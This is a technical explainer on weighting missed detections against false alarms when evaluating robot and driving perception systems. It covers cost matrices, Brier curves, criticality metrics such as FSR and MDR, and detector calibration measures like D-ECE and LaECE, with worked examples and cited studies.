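The Brier score and log loss give a missed pedestrian and a false alarm the same penalty if the classifier was equally confident in both. For a robot, the miss may cause a collision, while the false alarm may cause only an unnecessary stop. An evaluator can account for this by giving each type of mistake its own weight, or by estimating how hard the robot would have to brake or swerve because of each individual mistake.

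### The cost matrix and the stopping threshold

A cost matrix lists the cost of each action in each situation. For a robot that either stops or goes, the simplest one is:

| | Pedestrian present | Nobody there |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | c_FP |
| Go | c_FN | 0 |

Here c_FP is the cost of an unnecessary stop (a false alarm) and c_FN is the cost of driving on when someone is there (a miss). If the probability of a pedestrian is p, stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP and going has an expected cost of p × c_FN. The robot should stop when going would cost more, which is when

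p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 10, the threshold for stopping is a pedestrian probability of 1/11, or about 0.091. The robot should then stop for a crop with a pedestrian probability of 0.10, even though the crop is nine times as likely to contain no pedestrian. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so an evaluator can decide how many unnecessary stops would be as bad as one collision without assigning an absolute cost to either.

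The zeros in the matrix are a simplification, since a necessary stop also takes time. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general formula, which uses the extra cost of the wrong action over the right one in each situation. If every stop costs 1, including stops for real pedestrians, the extra cost of a miss is 10 − 1 = 9 and the threshold becomes 0.10.

The rule is guaranteed to be optimal only if the probabilities are calibrated, because it treats p as the real frequency of pedestrians. To show what happens when they aren't, the table gives the total cost of classifiers A and B on the 1,000 test crops when a false alarm costs 1. The last two columns use whichever threshold gives the lowest total cost on those crops.

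| Cost of a miss | Threshold from the rule | A | B | A, cheapest threshold | B, cheapest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 20 | 220 | 20 | 220 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 800 | 1,800 | 20 | 800 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 800 | 800 | 20 | 800 |

If a miss has a weight of 10 and a false alarm has a weight of 1, both classifiers would have a weighted error of 220 at the default threshold of 0.5, from 20 misses and 20 false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.091 reduces A's weighted error by 200, because A assigns the pedestrians it missed a probability of 0.40. It doesn't reduce B's, because B assigns them a probability of 0.01, which is still below the threshold.

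At a miss cost of 50, the threshold falls to 0.020. Both classifiers give ordinary background a pedestrian probability of 0.06, so the robot stops for all 800 background crops. With A, it also stops for every pedestrian, so the total cost is 800. With B, it still misses 20 pedestrians, which adds 1,000 and brings the total to 1,800, compared with 1,020 if the threshold had stayed at 0.5. None of the 780 crops at 0.06 shows a pedestrian, so a calibrated classifier would have given them probabilities much closer to 0, and the robot would have driven on.

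Elkan describes a similar fault in naive Bayes classifiers, whose probabilities tend to be too close to 0 or 1 but usually rank examples correctly. Elkan advises keeping the classifier and finding a better threshold by experiment. This would work for A, where any threshold between 0.06 and 0.40 gives a cost of 20, but not for B, because the pedestrians that B misses score below the background.

Engineers sometimes build the costs into training instead by changing the mix of examples. To move a classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.091, they would keep only a tenth of the background crops. Elkan argues that this has little effect on naive Bayes classifiers and decision trees, and recommends training on the original mix and applying the costs afterwards.

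The total cost also depends on how common pedestrians are. They make up 20% of this test set, but suppose they make up only 1% of the crops a robot meets in use. If B's error rates stay the same, 1,000 crops would contain about one miss and 25 false alarms, for a cost of 35, most of it now from false alarms. The probabilities need adjusting too. If images within each class look the same as before, Elkan's correction multiplies the predicted odds of a pedestrian by the ratio of the new odds of meeting one to the old odds. A probability of 0.40 that was correct when pedestrians made up 20% of crops becomes 0.026, below the stopping threshold of 0.091.

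### Cost curves and the Brier score

Few evaluators know the exact cost ratio, so it makes sense to plot the cost over a range of ratios. The horizontal axis of a cost curve is the cost proportion, c = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN), which is also the stopping threshold. If the two costs add up to 1, a false alarm costs c, a miss costs 1 − c, and the height of the curve is

average cost = c × (false alarms / N) + (1 − c) × (misses / N)

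*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) distinguishes two versions of the curve. One uses the threshold that minimizes loss at each c, which is optimistic because nobody may know that threshold in practice. The other, the Brier curve, sets the threshold equal to c, as the stopping rule does. The gap between the curves is the loss due to poor calibration, and its position shows which cost ratios are most affected. For A, the gap is widest just below c = 0.06, where a miss is weighted about 16 times as heavily as a false alarm and the robot begins to stop for everything.

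The area under the Brier curve connects the Brier score to costs. If a crop shows a pedestrian and has a pedestrian probability of p, the robot drives on whenever c is above p, at a cost of 1 − c. Averaged over all values of c from 0 to 1, this cost is (1 − p)² / 2. For a background crop, the average is p² / 2. Both are half the squared error, so the average cost is half the Brier score, or 0.009 for A and 0.021 for B. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives the average as the whole Brier score, which would be right if the two error costs added up to 2 instead of 1. The factor of two doesn't affect which classifier ranks higher.

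The Brier score is therefore an average over cost ratios that gives equal weight to every value of c, not to every ratio. Half the weight goes to cases where a false alarm is worse than a miss. Only 9% goes to cases where a miss is more than ten times as bad as a false alarm, and 1% to those where it is more than 100 times as bad. Log loss spreads its weight evenly over the logarithm of the ratio, so the range from 10 to 100 counts as much as the range from 1 to 10. This suits an evaluator concerned about very costly misses.

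Flores and colleagues also show how to average over a plausible range only. For values of c between a and b, the evaluator clips the probabilities p and the labels y to that range. With costs that add up to 1,

average cost = [mean of (y − clip(p))² − mean of (y − clip(y))²] / (2 × (b − a))

If a miss is between 5 and 15 times as bad as a false alarm, c lies between 0.0625 and 0.167. The average cost over that range is 0.0023 for A and 0.020 for B. B's average cost is almost nine times A's, compared with 2.4 times over the full range.

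Restricting the range of cost ratios can reverse a ranking of classifiers. Flores and colleagues compared models that predict breast cancer risk, for which treatment guidelines suggest thresholds between 1.66% and 3%. One model had the worst Brier score over all ratios, 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for each of the other three, but the lowest average cost within the treatment range, 0.000545 compared with 0.000662. A cost curve would show both results. Lane notes that engineers can also use these curves to build a hybrid that switches to the best classifier for the current cost range.

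The method of choosing the threshold also affects the ranking. *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011) compared a naive Bayes model with a decision tree over all values of c. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the expected loss was 0.510 for naive Bayes and 0.375 for the decision tree. Setting the threshold equal to c reduced these losses to 0.328 and 0.231. But when the threshold was set so that the share of positive predictions equalled c, naive Bayes had the lower loss, at 0.188 versus 0.248. An evaluator should therefore calculate expected loss using the threshold rule that the robot will use.

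### Why higher recall isn't always safer

In automatic emergency braking, a false alarm can cost more than a miss. If the system misses a pedestrian, an attentive driver may still stop in time, but if it brakes hard for nothing at motorway speed, the car behind may run into it. If a false alarm costs 10 and a miss costs 1, the threshold rises to 0.91, and A again costs 20 while B costs 220. This time most of B's cost comes from its 20 confident false alarms rather than its missed pedestrians. Avoiding misses would matter more again at low speed, or if drivers had stopped paying attention.

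Some evaluators handle unequal costs with F-beta, a version of F1 that gives recall more weight when β is above 1:

F_β = (1 + β²) × TP / ((1 + β²) × TP + β² × FN + FP)

The formula multiplies misses by β², but it also includes correct detections, so the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm depends on the score. Near a given value of F_β, one extra miss lowers the score as much as (1 + β²) / F_β − 1 extra false alarms. With β = 2, a miss counts as much as about 4.6 false alarms for a classifier that scores 0.9, and as much as 9 for one that scores 0.5. Both ratios are higher than the 4 that the evaluator may have intended.

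F-beta can also give a higher score to the classifier with the higher total cost. Suppose a miss costs 10, a false alarm costs 1, and β² is 10. On 200 pedestrians, one classifier misses none and raises 210 false alarms, while another misses 20 and raises none. Their total costs are 210 and 200, but the first has the higher F-beta score, 0.913 versus 0.908. Stating the costs and adding them up is simpler.

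Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray found in a simulation that high recall can prevent a system from meeting its requirements (*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, 2021). A car approaches a spot on the pavement where there is a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. It must stop beside a pedestrian, must not stop there for anything else, and must not stop earlier on the road. The researchers wrote these requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for specifying what must happen over time.

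At each step, the simulation draws a label using the probabilities in the classifier's confusion matrix, and the car changes speed accordingly. This makes the drive a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one, and existing software can calculate how likely the car is to meet each requirement. Higher recall with lower precision made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian but also more likely to stop when there wasn't one, while higher precision with lower recall did the opposite. Maximising either measure therefore couldn't satisfy all the requirements.

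The simulation also shows how errors build up over a drive. In one case, the classifier recognises a pedestrian two-thirds of the time and the car starts at its top speed. To stop in the right place, the car needs nine labels in a row that make it slow down, each with a probability of 0.8, and then a correct "pedestrian" label. The probability of this sequence is 0.8⁹ × 0.667 = 0.0895, which the paper gives as 0.895, apparently a misplaced decimal point. The calculation assumes that the labels are independent, but a real classifier that misreads an object in one frame may well misread it in the next, so the true probability could be quite different.

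### Misses in critical classes

With more than two classes, some confusions matter far more than others. If a classifier labels a pedestrian as a cyclist, the car should still brake, but if it labels the pedestrian as background, the car may not. An evaluator can divide the classes into critical and safe ones and calculate

critical-class miss rate = critical inputs accepted and labelled as a safe class / critical inputs accepted

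Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, call this the critical false negative rate. It excludes confusion between two critical classes. If the robot accepts only labels with a confidence of at least 0.9, A's rate is 0 out of 180 pedestrians and B's is 20 out of 200, or 10%. As with the remaining error rate, the evaluator should also report coverage. Here, coverage is the share of critical inputs accepted, which is 90% for A and 100% for B.

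Toure and Stephens tested whether a score for the critical classes would reduce these misses. Their classifier graded photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, and two of the four grades required treatment. They ran the network 30 times on each image with slightly different weights. For each critical class, they divided the variance of its 30 probabilities by twice their average, and rejected the images with the highest values. Dividing by the average matters because the probability of a rare class is usually close to 0, so it has little room to vary.

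When the classifier accepted 80% of the images, the critical-class miss rate was 30.2% with this score and 43.9% with ordinary confidence. Both rates are high, and nobody has shown that the improvement carries over to robots. A different score performed best when the researchers varied the network another way, so an evaluator would have to compare the scores on the robot's own classifier.

Averages over all classes can hide this type of error. *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?* (Rudas and Kuzmenko, 2026) tested how well three small open models judged how dangerously close people were in images from a mobile robot's camera. Before any extra training, two of the models had almost the same F1 averaged over the four danger levels, 0.228 for InternVL and 0.219 for Qwen. But InternVL recognised only 2.6% of the high-danger images, compared with 39.5%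 for Qwen and the 25% expected from guessing.

With some extra training and a longer prompt, Qwen's recall for high danger rose to 79%, but its precision was very low and its results on the other levels were poor. With such low precision, a robot that acted on every warning would keep stopping for people at a safe distance. Rudas and Kuzmenko conclude that it isn't yet clear whether a robot could use such a model as a safety system.

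### Weighting each error by its effect on the car

A critical-class miss rate still counts a missed pedestrian in the car's path the same as one on the far pavement. Philion, Kar and Fidler proposed a planner-based score in 2020 that distinguishes the two. It runs a trained planner once with the annotated objects and once with the detected objects. The planner gives every position the car might move to a probability, P in the first run and Q in the second, and the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P × ln(P / Q).

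For example, suppose the planner assigns a probability of 0.9 to braking and 0.1 to continuing when a pedestrian is detected. If missing the pedestrian changes these to 0.2 and 0.8, the score is 1.15. If missing a parked car in a side street doesn't change the plan, the score is 0. The score depends on the planner, so missing a cyclist would also score 0 if the planner ignored cyclists.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, object that such scores don't give each error an interpretable physical quantity. They propose three measures that need no planner:

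- False Speed Reduction (FSR) estimates the speed a car would lose by braking for a phantom, an object that isn't there. In each frame, the braking needed is v² / (2 × (R − v × t)), where v is the closing speed, R is the distance and t is the reaction time, set at 0.3 seconds. FSR is the average of this braking over the frames that require any, multiplied by the phantom's total duration.
- Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR) is the hardest braking that a missed object would require in any frame. If G is the gap left after the reaction time, u is the closing speed at that moment and a is the object's own acceleration (negative if it is braking), the braking needed is u² / (2G) − a, up to a limit of 10 m/s².
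- Lateral Evasion Acceleration (LEA) is the sideways acceleration needed to steer clear, 2d / T². Here d is the shorter of the sideways distances needed to pass on the left or right, and T is the time left before the predicted collision, minus the reaction time.

A car travelling at 10 m/s towards a phantom 30 metres ahead would need to brake at 100 / (2 × 27), or 1.85 m/s². If it braked at that average rate for two seconds, its FSR would be 3.7 m/s. To move 2 metres sideways in two seconds, the car would need an LEA of 1 m/s².

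Kaul and colleagues tested three perception systems on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public driving datasets. AB3DMOT and CenterPoint use laser scans, and BEVFusion adds camera images. The table counts tracks, each of which follows one missed or phantom car over time. A miss is critical if its MDR is at least 4 m/s², and a phantom is critical if its FSR is at least 2.5 m/s.

| Dataset and system | Missed cars | Of which critical | Phantom cars | Of which critical |
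|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, AB3DMOT | 3,252 | 696 | 36,239 | 4,816 |
| nuScenes, CenterPoint | 3,554 | 764 | 40,172 | 3,468 |
| nuScenes, BEVFusion | 3,865 | 919 | 3,440 | 454 |
| Argoverse 2, AB3DMOT | 9,074 | 2,024 | 56,614 | 312 |
| Argoverse 2, CenterPoint | 8,162 | 1,560 | 108,054 | 372 |
| Argoverse 2, BEVFusion | 8,617 | 1,827 | 7,490 | 100 |

Kaul and colleagues report that 65% to 93% of errors fell below their criticality thresholds. The counts in the table give an even higher share, about 99%, for phantom cars on Argoverse 2. Weighting by severity can also reverse a comparison between models. On nuScenes, CenterPoint produced more phantom cars than AB3DMOT, but its total FSR was a third lower (39,955 m/s versus 60,242 m/s) because its phantoms caused less braking on average.

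It is better to treat FSR as a score than as a predicted slowdown, because it applies the average braking to the phantom's whole duration and can therefore exceed the car's speed. The largest FSR for a single phantom was 200 m/s (720 km/h), more speed than any car could lose.

The count of critical misses is also inflated because the software scores any object whose possible positions overlap the ego vehicle's within five seconds, without accounting for lanes or barriers. About 90% of the critical missed cars on nuScenes were outside the ego vehicle's path. In one scene, a missed car directly ahead and two on the opposite side of the road all reached the maximum MDR of 10 m/s². LEA was low for all three. For the car ahead it was about 0.5 m/s², so a gentle lane change would have avoided that car if the next lane was free.

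A stricter overlap test kept only 2% of misses and 1% of phantoms, but it could overlook collisions that depend on a later manoeuvre. Kaul and colleagues say their measures help find errors worth investigating but do not replace closed-loop tests, in which the car's reactions to what it perceives change what happens next. The measures don't use the detector's confidence, but an evaluator could rank the confident errors by MDR or FSR to find those that are both dangerous and unlikely to trigger a fallback.

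A driving system's own estimate of severity can also be wrong. In June 2024, Waymo recalled the software in 672 cars after one hit a wooden utility pole in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona, while pulling over at low speed. The software had given the pole a low damage score, and the car's map did not adequately show the hard edge of the road. Waymo's update corrected both. A damage score implies that the software had registered the pole, so a test of detection recall could have counted it as a success. Evaluators should therefore test the severity values a system assigns to objects as well as the labels.

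### Who decides what an error costs

An evaluator who doesn't state a cost ratio still implies one by choosing a metric; accuracy, for example, treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024, and found that accuracy was the most common measure for two-class problems at two of them, used in more than half of the papers.

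Researchers disagree about whether averaging over many cost ratios is any better. Flores and colleagues cite David Hand's objection that the ordinary AUROC weights costs by the classifier's own scores, so the assumed severity of a miss depends on the classifier. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reply that AUROC does measure expected loss if the threshold depends on the share of positive predictions. That rule would be unusual for a robot, which would have to stop for a set proportion of images whatever they showed. Medical statisticians have criticised the Brier score because it includes cost ratios that no doctor would consider.

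The clipped score addresses that criticism, but someone must still choose the range. Doctors don't agree on one for breast cancer. Treating patients at a risk of 1.66% implies that a missed cancer is 59 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, while a threshold of 3% implies a ratio of 32. Patients also differ in how they weigh survival against side effects. On the road, failing to detect a pedestrian mostly harms that pedestrian, while a false alarm delays the passengers and endangers people in the car behind. A developer, a regulator and a pedestrians' group could therefore each defend a different ratio.

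It may not be necessary to settle the argument in order to choose a classifier. The evaluator can ask each party for a ratio and check whether the same classifier wins at all of them. If one classifier makes fewer misses but more false alarms than another, the ratio at which they cost the same is

break-even ratio = extra false alarms / misses avoided

On nuScenes, AB3DMOT had 223 fewer critical misses than BEVFusion but 4,362 more critical phantoms, so their weighted error totals are equal when a critical miss counts about 20 times as much as a critical phantom. Of the three systems, BEVFusion has the lowest total if a miss counts ten times as much, and AB3DMOT does if it counts 50 times as much. On Argoverse 2, CenterPoint has the lowest total at both ratios, so people who disagree about which of the two is right would still choose the same system.

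The evaluator should also vary which errors count. If only a tenth of each system's critical misses on nuScenes were in the car's path, and all the phantom detections still mattered, the break-even ratio between AB3DMOT and BEVFusion would rise from 20 to 196. BEVFusion would then have the lowest weighted error total at ratios of both 10 and 50.

For classifiers that output probabilities, the evaluator can compare Brier curves over the whole disputed range of cost ratios and check whether they cross. The curves for A and B meet at some ratios, but B's is never lower, so people who disagree about the cost of a missed pedestrian can still prefer A on this test set.

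## Object detectors and missed objects

Classifiers A and B are given ready-made crops, so they assign a probability to each of the 200 pedestrians in their test set, including the 20 that both miss. An object detector has to find the objects itself. If it overlooks a pedestrian, it outputs no box for that pedestrian, and so there is no confidence to check. A calibration measure that uses only the output boxes leaves out these missed pedestrians, which are the most dangerous kind of error.

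### Matching boxes to objects

The evaluator first has to decide which boxes are right. The usual test of position is intersection over union (IoU), which compares the detector's box with the one an annotator drew:

IoU = area where the two boxes overlap / total area that they cover

Suppose a pedestrian's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes overlap by 3,000 square pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.60. If the detector's box is 20 pixels off, the IoU falls to 0.33. The same shift lowers the IoU more when the object is small. A shift of 4 pixels gives an IoU of 0.82 for this pedestrian but only 0.33 for a distant one whose box is 8 pixels wide.

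Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) describe the standard matching procedure in *What's in the Black Box?*, a study of why detectors miss objects. The evaluator takes the predicted boxes in order of confidence, highest first. A box is a true positive if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5 with an object that no earlier box has matched. Any other box is a false positive, including a second box on an already matched pedestrian. Unmatched objects are false negatives. There are no true negatives, because an image has no fixed number of places where a detector could have put a box.

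Some benchmarks use a different test of position. For example, nuScenes compares the centres of 3D boxes, because a slight shift reduces the IoU of small 3D boxes to almost zero. The choice of test affects how many objects count as missed, so evaluators should report which one they used.

### Average precision

The standard summary of a detector's accuracy is average precision (AP), the area under its precision-recall curve. Suppose an image contains four pedestrians and a detector outputs five boxes.

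| Confidence | Matches a pedestrian? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | No | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | No | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Recall rises by 0.25 at each match, so AP = 0.25 × (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75) = 0.69. Published versions of AP smooth the curve first, which makes almost no difference here. Evaluators usually average AP over all classes and call the result mAP.

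The confidences only determine the order of the rows, so AP would still be 0.69 if the detector halved all of them. Two detectors can therefore have the same AP and very different calibration. *Beyond Classification* (2023) reports that on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, RetinaNet and FCOS had the same AP for medium-sized objects, but FCOS was better calibrated.

AP also ignores false alarms that rank below the last match, so adding a hundred more at the bottom of the table would leave it at 0.69. A detector gets its best AP with no confidence threshold, but a robot would use one. With a threshold of 0.7, the robot in this example would receive three boxes, one of them a false alarm, and miss two of the four pedestrians.

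### Judging a detector at its operating threshold

*Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) argues that evaluators should test a detector at the threshold it will use. COCO's rules allow up to 100 boxes per image. The ATSS detector output an average of 86.4 boxes per image, although the images contain only 7.3 labelled objects on average.

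The extra boxes can distort calibration results. Oksuz and colleagues showed this by adding one-pixel dummy boxes with a confidence of 0. These boxes are always wrong, so a confidence of 0 is perfectly calibrated. As they added more dummies, AP didn't change, but the measured calibration error fell.

To choose a threshold, they use the localisation-recall-precision (LRP) error:

LRP = (false positives + false negatives + sum of position errors) / (false positives + false negatives + true positives)

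The position error of a matched box runs from 0 for a perfect fit to 1 for a box that barely passes the IoU test. If the three matched boxes in the example each have a position error of 0.4, LRP is 0.70 with no confidence threshold, 0.64 with a threshold of 0.5 and 0.76 with a threshold of 0.7. On COCO, the best threshold was around 0.30 for ATSS and 0.70 for the older Faster R-CNN. At those thresholds, both detectors output about six boxes per image. Using the same threshold for every detector would have favoured one of them.

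LRP counts a missed object the same as a false alarm, which may be wrong for a car. Oksuz and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on one set of driving images, chose its thresholds with LRP and tested it on 45,000 images from another set. After recalibration, the detector's calibration error was about 10%. But it missed 58.1% of the objects, while only 13.2% of its boxes were false alarms, according to figures that Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) quote in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*. A box needed an IoU of just 0.1 to match an object, so badly placed boxes explain few of these misses.

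The problem also occurs in robot manipulation. Singh, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetica*, compared detectors of household objects on a benchmark that uses no threshold. When they raised the threshold to 0.9, the accuracy of most detectors dropped sharply.

### Detection calibration error

The detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) applies the binned ECE to boxes, with precision in place of accuracy:

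D-ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |precision_b − confidence_b|

Here N is the number of boxes the detector outputs, and n_b is the number in bin b. Objects without a box don't appear in the formula.

Suppose a test set contains 100 pedestrians and a detector outputs 90 boxes, each with a confidence of 0.99 and each matching a different pedestrian. D-ECE is |1 − 0.99| = 0.01, which is close to perfect, but the detector has missed 10% of the pedestrians.

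Raising the threshold can improve D-ECE by making the detector miss objects. Suppose the detector had also found the other ten pedestrians, each with a confidence of 0.20. With those boxes included, D-ECE is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.089. A threshold of 0.3 removes them and cuts D-ECE to 0.01, but the detector then misses all ten pedestrians.

The same loss of information would occur if A and B were each the last stage of a detector with a threshold of 0.5. Each would output 200 boxes, 180 of them correct, and no box for the 20 missed pedestrians. A gave those pedestrians a probability of 0.40 and B gave them 0.01, but the output would not show this difference.

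*A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) recommends measures that also include the detector's background predictions. This puts missed objects back into the calculation but may give them very little weight. RetinaNet considers 163,206 candidate boxes in an image of 640 by 480 pixels. If 50 of them cover a missed pedestrian, they make up only 0.03% of the boxes, so the evaluator still needs to count misses separately.

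Calibration can also vary across the image. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) therefore groups boxes by horizontal position, vertical position, width and height as well as confidence. Five bins for each of these five quantities make 3,125 groups, so many will be empty unless the test set is very large.

### What a confidence of 0.8 means for a box

D-ECE treats a box that barely passes the IoU test the same as one that fits exactly. Oksuz and colleagues proposed the localisation-aware calibration error (LaECE) to account for how well a box fits. It compares confidence with the product of precision and the average IoU of the matched boxes, then averages the result over classes. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues later proposed LaECE₀ in *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (2024), which drops the 0.5 cut-off and compares confidence directly with average IoU. A box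 with an IoU of 0.48 would need a confidence of 0 under LaECE but 0.48 under LaECE₀.

A confidence of 0.8 therefore has a different meaning under each measure:

- **D-ECE:** 80% of boxes with this confidence match an object of the right class.
- **LaECE:** precision times average IoU is 0.8, for example because every box matches an object with an average IoU of 0.8.
- **LaECE₀:** the average IoU of all boxes with this confidence is 0.8, counting boxes that overlap no object of their class as 0.

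Kuzucu and colleagues prefer the last meaning because it gives later software more detail about each box. But it combines doubt about whether an object is there with doubt about how well the box fits. A confidence of 0.45 could mean that half the boxes contain no object and the rest fit well, with an IoU of 0.9. It could also mean that every box is on a real object but fits poorly. A car would brake unnecessarily half the time in the first case and never in the second. A robot that uses the confidence to decide whether to stop needs a probability, so 0.8 should mean an 80% chance that an object of that class is there, as under D-ECE.

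The position can then have its own measure of uncertainty. In *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) calculate the uncertainty of each 3D box without retraining the detector. Each box is described by nine numbers: three for its centre, three for its dimensions, one for its heading and two for its velocity. The method makes small random changes to the network's weights, reruns the detector after each change and measures how much the nine numbers vary. Ten changes require 11 runs, including the original, regardless of the number of boxes. The method captures uncertainty from gaps in what the network has learned but not from sensor noise.

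An evaluator can check such uncertainties by turning them into intervals. A 90% interval for a car's position should contain the true position 90% of the time. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) averaged the gap between stated and actual coverage over all interval sizes. For the centres of boxes from a camera-based detector, a simple correction for each class reduced the gap from 4.4 to 1.7 percentage points. They could calculate the gap only for boxes that matched an object, and position uncertainty gives no information about objects that have no box.

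### Accuracy and calibration on different boxes

Kuzucu and colleagues found that researchers commonly calculated AP from the 100 most confident boxes in each image but D-ECE only from boxes with a confidence above 0.30. A detector could therefore score well on both measures even if no single threshold produced both scores. The choice of threshold also affected rankings, as RS R-CNN had the worst D-ECE of five detectors at 0.30 and the best at 0.70.

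This mattered for a debate about how to improve calibration. Several groups had added a calibration term to training, and their detectors appeared to beat detectors given simple corrections after training. Kuzucu and colleagues repeated the comparison using Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector. They split COCO's validation set of about 5,000 images in two, fitted the corrections on one part and tested them on the other. Cal-DETR is a version of Deformable DETR trained for better calibration. Platt scaling adjusts the confidences with two constants, and isotonic regression fits a curve that never falls. The table gives results in per cent, with calibration measured at a threshold of 0.30.

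| Version of Deformable DETR | D-ECE | LaECE | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.8 | 13.2 | 44.1 |
| Cal-DETR | 8.7 | 12.9 | 44.4 |
| Platt scaling, fitted for D-ECE | 0.9 | 16.3 | 44.1 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted for D-ECE | 1.3 | 15.7 | 44.1 |
| Platt scaling, fitted for LaECE | 11.0 | 11.5 | 44.1 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted for LaECE | 10.2 | 8.9 | 43.7 |

Platt scaling reduced D-ECE from 12.8% to 0.9% and left AP unchanged because it kept the boxes in the same order. The corrections that worked best for D-ECE made LaECE worse than no correction did. D-ECE and LaECE define confidence differently, and one score can't fit both definitions, so engineers need to choose a definition before they fit the correction.

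The simple methods looked weak in earlier studies partly because those studies fitted them on a different dataset. When Kuzucu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression this way, it worsened D-ECE from 12.8% to 14.2%. Earlier studies also trained the standard detector too little on the Cityscapes street scenes. Its D-ECE was 13.8% with the usual settings, compared with 8.4% for Cal-DETR. Longer training on larger images reduced these figures to 2.9% and 4.0%, respectively.

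In their own protocol, they choose thresholds on validation data, then measure LRP and LaECE₀ on the same boxes. On Cityscapes, isotonic regression reduced LaECE₀ from 20.3% to 9.0%, while Cal-DETR scored 21.3%. Across 14 detectors on COCO, isotonic regression reduced LaECE₀ from 10.6–34.4% to 6.7–8.9%. The best-calibrated detector, Co-DETR, still missed 22.7% of the objects.

A 2026 study by Beemelmanns and colleagues supports the case for simple corrections. They tested 3D detectors on nuScenes and averaged D-ECE over 12 thresholds, from 0.05 to 0.60, so that the result would not depend on a single threshold.

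| Method | D-ECE, camera detector | D-ECE, laser detector |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.6% | 15.5% |
| Cal-DETR's training method | 9.3% | 15.5% |
| Isotonic regression, one curve for all classes | 7.5% | 9.9% |
| Isotonic regression, one curve per class | 3.0% | 1.9% |

Most of the gain came from fitting each class separately, because a few common classes dominate nuScenes and a shared curve mainly fits those. The comparison puts Cal-DETR at a disadvantage because it was developed for 2D boxes. Penquitt and colleagues also found that isotonic regression beat Platt scaling and greatly reduced calibration error for every detector and dataset they tried.

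*Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) makes a narrower case for calibration during training. It covers people who appear as tiny shapes in infrared drone images, where a slight shift can turn a good detection into a failed match. The network then learns the wrong confidence during training, which a later correction can't repair. *Choosing Supervised Post-Processing for Frozen Person Detectors* (2026) evaluates the complete output after thresholding, because calibration results depend on the matching rule, the threshold and the other processing steps.

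### Whether a box existed below the threshold

A detector may find an object and still output no box for it. The detectors that Miller and colleagues studied start with thousands of candidate boxes, adjust their edges and score each one. They then discard candidates that have low scores or overlap a higher-scoring box of the same class. They can lose an object at any of these stages.

On COCO, with a threshold of 0.3, Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of objects and RetinaNet 32.7%. Miller and colleagues traced each miss to its cause.

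| Cause of the miss | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate box fitted the object | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| The adjustment moved the box off the object | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| A box fitted, but no class scored 0.3 | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| A box fitted, but only a wrong class scored 0.3 | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| A worse-fitting box with a higher score replaced the right one | 7.1% | 6.6% |

In most cases, the detector placed a box well but scored it as background. This was even more common in images from robots exploring underground, where it caused 82.8% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 94.6% of RetinaNet's. For objects that a person rotated in front of a humanoid robot, the main cause of misses was confusion with another class. A benchmark of internet photographs may therefore be a poor guide to why a robot's detector fails. Both detectors are old, and the analysis doesn't cover newer transformer-based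 designs.

For each miss, the evaluator should save the highest score that any well-placed candidate gave to the right class. If the threshold is 0.3, lowering it slightly would fix a miss with a score of 0.28, while a miss with a score of 0.001 is closer to a confident error. If the supplier's software exposes only the final boxes, the evaluator can't tell these two kinds of miss apart and should ask for the candidates.

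Lowering the threshold increases false alarms. With YOLOv8x, a more recent detector, Taylor and colleagues had to accept between 43 and 117 false alarms per image to keep the average share of objects missed at night to 20% or less. Another option is to look for conflicting results between the detector's stages. Whenever Faster R-CNN scored a well-placed box as background, its earlier stage had already marked the area as likely to contain an object. Miller and colleagues suggest that a marked area with no final box could trigger a warning.

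In the COCO test, about 40% of the misses had a final box that overlapped the object but fitted it poorly. A car might still brake for such a box, so the evaluator should count these misses separately from objects with no box nearby.

### Misses by distance, size and duration

A miss rate of 10% could mean that the detector overlooks a few distant figures or that it fails on people directly in front of the car. The evaluator should therefore report the number of objects and the number missed in each distance range, with range limits based on stopping distance. For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs 22.5 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers before the brakes engage, so missing a pedestrian at 20 metres matters far more than missing one at 80.

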